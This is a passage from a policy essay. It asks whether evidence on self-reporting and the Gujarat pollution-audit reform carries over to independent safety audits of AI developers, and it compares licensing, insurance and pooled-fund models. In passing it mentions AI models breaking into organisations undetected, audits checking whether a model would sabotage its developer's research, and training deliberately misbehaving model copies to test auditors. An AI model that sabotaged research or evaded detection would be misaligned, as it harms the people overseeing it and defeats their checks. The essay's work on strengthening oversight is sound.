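P is a probability in Los Angeles, and P\* is a probability in New York. The outcome is y, and do(x) means researchers impose treatment x instead of letting people choose it. The age group is z, and Σ<sub>z</sub> means adding up the results for all age groups.

The same reasoning works for capture rates. If reporting differs between two hospitals only because their mix of harms differs, then

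C\* = Σ<sub>z</sub> C(z) × M\*(z)

C\* is the new hospital's capture rate. C(z) is the old hospital's capture rate for harms of severity z, and M\*(z) is the share of the new hospital's harms of that severity.

The surgeons in Peponis and colleagues' study reported severe injuries more often than mild ones. This table applies their rates to an invented hospital:

| Severity | Old capture rate, C(z) | New share of harms, M\*(z) | Rate × share |
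|---|---|---|---|
| Class I (mildest) | 13.2% | 20% | 2.64% |
| Class II | 35.3% | 30% | 10.59% |
| Class III | 36.8% | 30% | 11.04% |
| Class IV | 55.6% | 20% | 11.12% |
| All | | 100% | about 35% |

In the original study, surgeons reported 81 of the 417 events in the notes, or 19%, because most were mild. The predicted rate is almost twice as high, even though the formula assumes that surgeons are no more candid than before.

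The formula needs the mix of harms that actually happened. If the new hospital took the mix from its own reports, it would give too much weight to severe harms, because surgeons report those more often, and predict a capture rate of about 40%.

The severity grades also have to mean the same thing in both places. In a variation on their example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. If New Yorkers are the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, adjusting for skill introduces an error. Similarly, if staff at the new hospital give the same injuries higher grades, its mix of harms will look more severe, and the formula will predict 35% when the true rate is still 19%.

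### When the rates themselves change

The formula fails if surgeons at the new hospital report the same kind of harm at a different rate. Suppose the hospital cuts surgeons' pay for every class III or IV injury, and surgeons respond by reporting half as many of them. The reporting rates for those classes fall to 18.4% and 27.8%, and the overall capture rate falls to about 24%, but the formula still predicts 35%. Better data on the mix of harms won't reveal the error, so someone has to check a sample of the new hospital's records against its reports.

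Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams in which they mark every mechanism that might differ between two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both. If every mechanism is marked, an experiment in the old setting can't help predict anything in the new one. When the old setting is a hospital and the new one is an AI company, the decision to report nearly always needs a mark, because the stakes are so different.

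A reform that worked in one place can fail in another even if people in both places have much the same motives. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright explains why in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012), where she distinguishes between knowing that a policy works somewhere and knowing that it will work for us. A cause usually needs supporting conditions, which she calls a "support team". Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers who took part in prenatal care and had their children's nutrition checked. Its founder has said that many places that want to copy it will obviously fail, and some of them lack the clinics that mothers would have to visit.

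The same policy can also have a different effect in a new place. A project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food for their children. The children ate more, and malnutrition fell. Bangladesh copied the project, but six years later malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere. Families often gave a child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which went to someone else. Many of the mothers also had little say over food, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran the household. Similarly, paying auditors from a central fund makes them independent only if their clients have no other way to pressure them.

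### Conditions to check

A finding about self-reports is more likely to transfer if these conditions hold:

- The same reporting step fails in both settings. Backchecks can expose an auditor who invents a reading, but they won't help a doctor who never thinks to ask patients with asthma about their jobs.
- Someone other than the reporter can measure the harm. Otherwise nobody can reward an accurate report, or tell whether a reform has made reports more accurate or just more numerous.
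- The stake is similar in size and falls on the same people. Larger prizes hardly increased lying in the die-roll experiments, but nobody could gain more than $50. A fine on a company may also have little effect on the employee who fills in the form.
- The chance of being found out is similar. A driver hit by a robotaxi can call the police, whereas two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.
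- Reporting brings similar protection or a similar penalty. Danish air traffic controllers reported more once a law protected them, but this is weak evidence about a company that expects prosecutors to use its report.
- Harms are frequent, and not rare and very large. If regulators backcheck a random 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one checked. An auditor who hides a single disaster has a 20% chance, and may have far more to gain.
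- Nobody compares individuals with organisations without an argument. In the banker studies, people could cheat alone. A company may need dozens of employees to stay quiet, which makes concealment harder, but it can also divide the decision so that nobody feels responsible.

When one of these conditions fails, the size of an effect usually becomes unreliable first. Its direction may still hold, but it can also reverse. For example, a penalty for late reports might lead one company to search its data sooner and another not to search at all.

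### Would the Gujarat reform make AI auditors more truthful?

In Gujarat, the number of pollution readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80% once factories could no longer choose or pay the auditors and accuracy affected the auditors' pay. AI developers' relationship with outside testers resembles the old system in Gujarat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers take part voluntarily, negotiate a separate contract with each tester and usually keep the terms confidential.

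Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed, and any certified team was qualified to measure a factory's smoke. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on outside safety tests of the most advanced AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees and METR between 21 and 50. These organisations also specialise. Apollo mainly tests for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A lottery can't help if only one team can do the work, and many other experts own shares in AI developers.

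However, a public body could stop developers from choosing lenient auditors without assigning auditors at random. It could appoint a lead auditor for several years and let that auditor hire specialists. This part of the reform should therefore transfer fairly well, but only if the law makes audits compulsory, because a developer that takes part voluntarily can reject an auditor by withdrawing.

Central payment would remove one reason for auditors to please developers. But higher fees alone probably did not make Gujarat's auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly would have cost an auditor who had previously measured nothing about 26,000 rupees more per factory. The average fee rose by only 21,000 rupees, so without backchecks, measuring nothing would still have paid better.

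AI auditors also depend on developers for access. A factory inspector can put a probe in the chimney, but an AI auditor may need internal records, interviews with staff and versions of the model that the public can't use. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may soften their findings to keep this access. Central payment won't make auditors independent if the developer can still decide who gets access, much as free food didn't lead to bigger meals in Bangladesh. Auditors would need a legal right of access and a rule requiring them to report any unjustified refusal as a mark against the developer.

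Even India hasn't clearly extended the payment reform nationwide. The 2025 national rules prohibit conflicts of interest, according to TaxTMI, but Mongabay India (2025) reports that the rules don't mention conflicts arising from how auditors are paid.

Backchecks would work well for some AI risks. A second team could rerun a fixed set of dangerous requests and count how many the model refuses. This could be more exact than measuring smoke, which changes from day to day, because a developer can keep an identical copy of the model. Without such a copy, the second team might test a different system, since developers often change both the model and the software around it.

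Many other AI risks have no standard measurement. Auditors may have to judge whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, or whether managers take warnings seriously. Brundage and colleagues note that such audits lack criteria that are both generally accepted and detailed enough. Two honest teams could therefore reach different conclusions, as the two Swedish teams did when they looked for harm in the same patient records. A backcheck would show that the teams disagree, but not which one is right.

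Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to transfer. For each pollutant, the researchers in Gujarat subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the normal spread of the backcheck readings, then averaged these scores. An average of zero meant that the auditor had, overall, reported as much pollution as the backcheckers. If a regulator paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second team, an auditor who found a danger that the second team missed would lose money, so auditors would do best by running familiar tests and reporting what everyone expected.

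A regulator could instead plant faults and pay auditors to find them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Researchers could similarly train a copy of a model to misbehave in a known way and mix it with ordinary copies. This would test the auditor's skill and honesty without anyone needing to know the truth about the original model. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and an auditor who could recognise the altered copy might work hard only on that one.

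The Gujarat reform would therefore probably make AI auditors more truthful about results that a second team can reproduce, if the auditors had guaranteed access. The experiment is much weaker evidence about judgements of rare and catastrophic risks. The 80% improvement shouldn't be used as a forecast in either case.

### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of outside audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels:

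| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with limited internal information |
| 2 | Months or longer | Important systems in more depth, internal documents and staff from several departments |
| 3 | Several years | All models in full, and any other area of concern |
| 4 | Continuous | Enough of the company to detect active attempts to deceive the auditor |

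They recommend level 1 for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The levels would help readers see how much an auditor had checked. But audits at levels 1 and 2 are better at catching honest mistakes than fraud, so they could easily miss deliberate concealment.

The levels also measure how thorough an audit is, but a thorough auditor can still write a dishonest report. Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates under the old rules, but they still made false reports. Brundage and colleagues' paper also lists alternatives to having developers pay auditors, but it recommends only more research, with progress by the end of 2026.

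Some of the proposal's backers have their own interest in its adoption. Its contributors include employees of METR and Apollo, which could receive more work if audits became common. The lead author, Miles Brundage, founded a nonprofit called AVERI to promote such audits. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI, and Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private auditors.

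Under Fathom's plan, the government would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which companies that pass gain public trust and more legal certainty. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five licensed verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully shield them from liability.

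AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these plans. The evidence from Gujarat strongly supports this objection. Auditors there were also licensed, but licensing did not keep them honest while factories chose and paid them. A certificate that helps a company in court would give the company even more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

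An article in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by noting that public companies can't approve their own accounts. But those companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of how badly this can go wrong. The licensing plans could avoid the problem if the licensing body assigned and paid the verifiers and repeated some of their tests.

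The AI Frontiers proposal would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a precedent. A fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection system.

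Boiler explosions were local accidents, whereas one AI failure could harm people in many countries at once. Suppose an insurer's liability is capped at $1 billion and a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers also pay only when someone can hold the developer liable for the harm.

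Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. This might keep insurers in the market, but they would also lose less in the worst disasters.

CSIS also wants an incident database modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, to supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses. That system is a poor model for this purpose, because its voluntary reports don't show how often errors happen. Insurers would need compulsory reports of clearly defined losses, or their own claims records.

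Pooled funding comes closest to the Gujarat reform. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to move to another company after a set period. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million, more than the £66 million the UK's AI Security Institute reports receiving each year.

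The companies could still put pressure on the fund as a whole. If one of the five left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, so its managers might hesitate to appoint an assessor whom a large contributor disliked. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy would be safer because no company could threaten to stop paying.

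The fund would also need access for the auditors and for the people who check their work, which Gujarat's factories could not refuse in the experiment. Koivula and Tlaie call for sufficient access and a protected way for assessors to report interference, but their plan does not include backchecks. The fund could start by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests that have clear, reproducible results.
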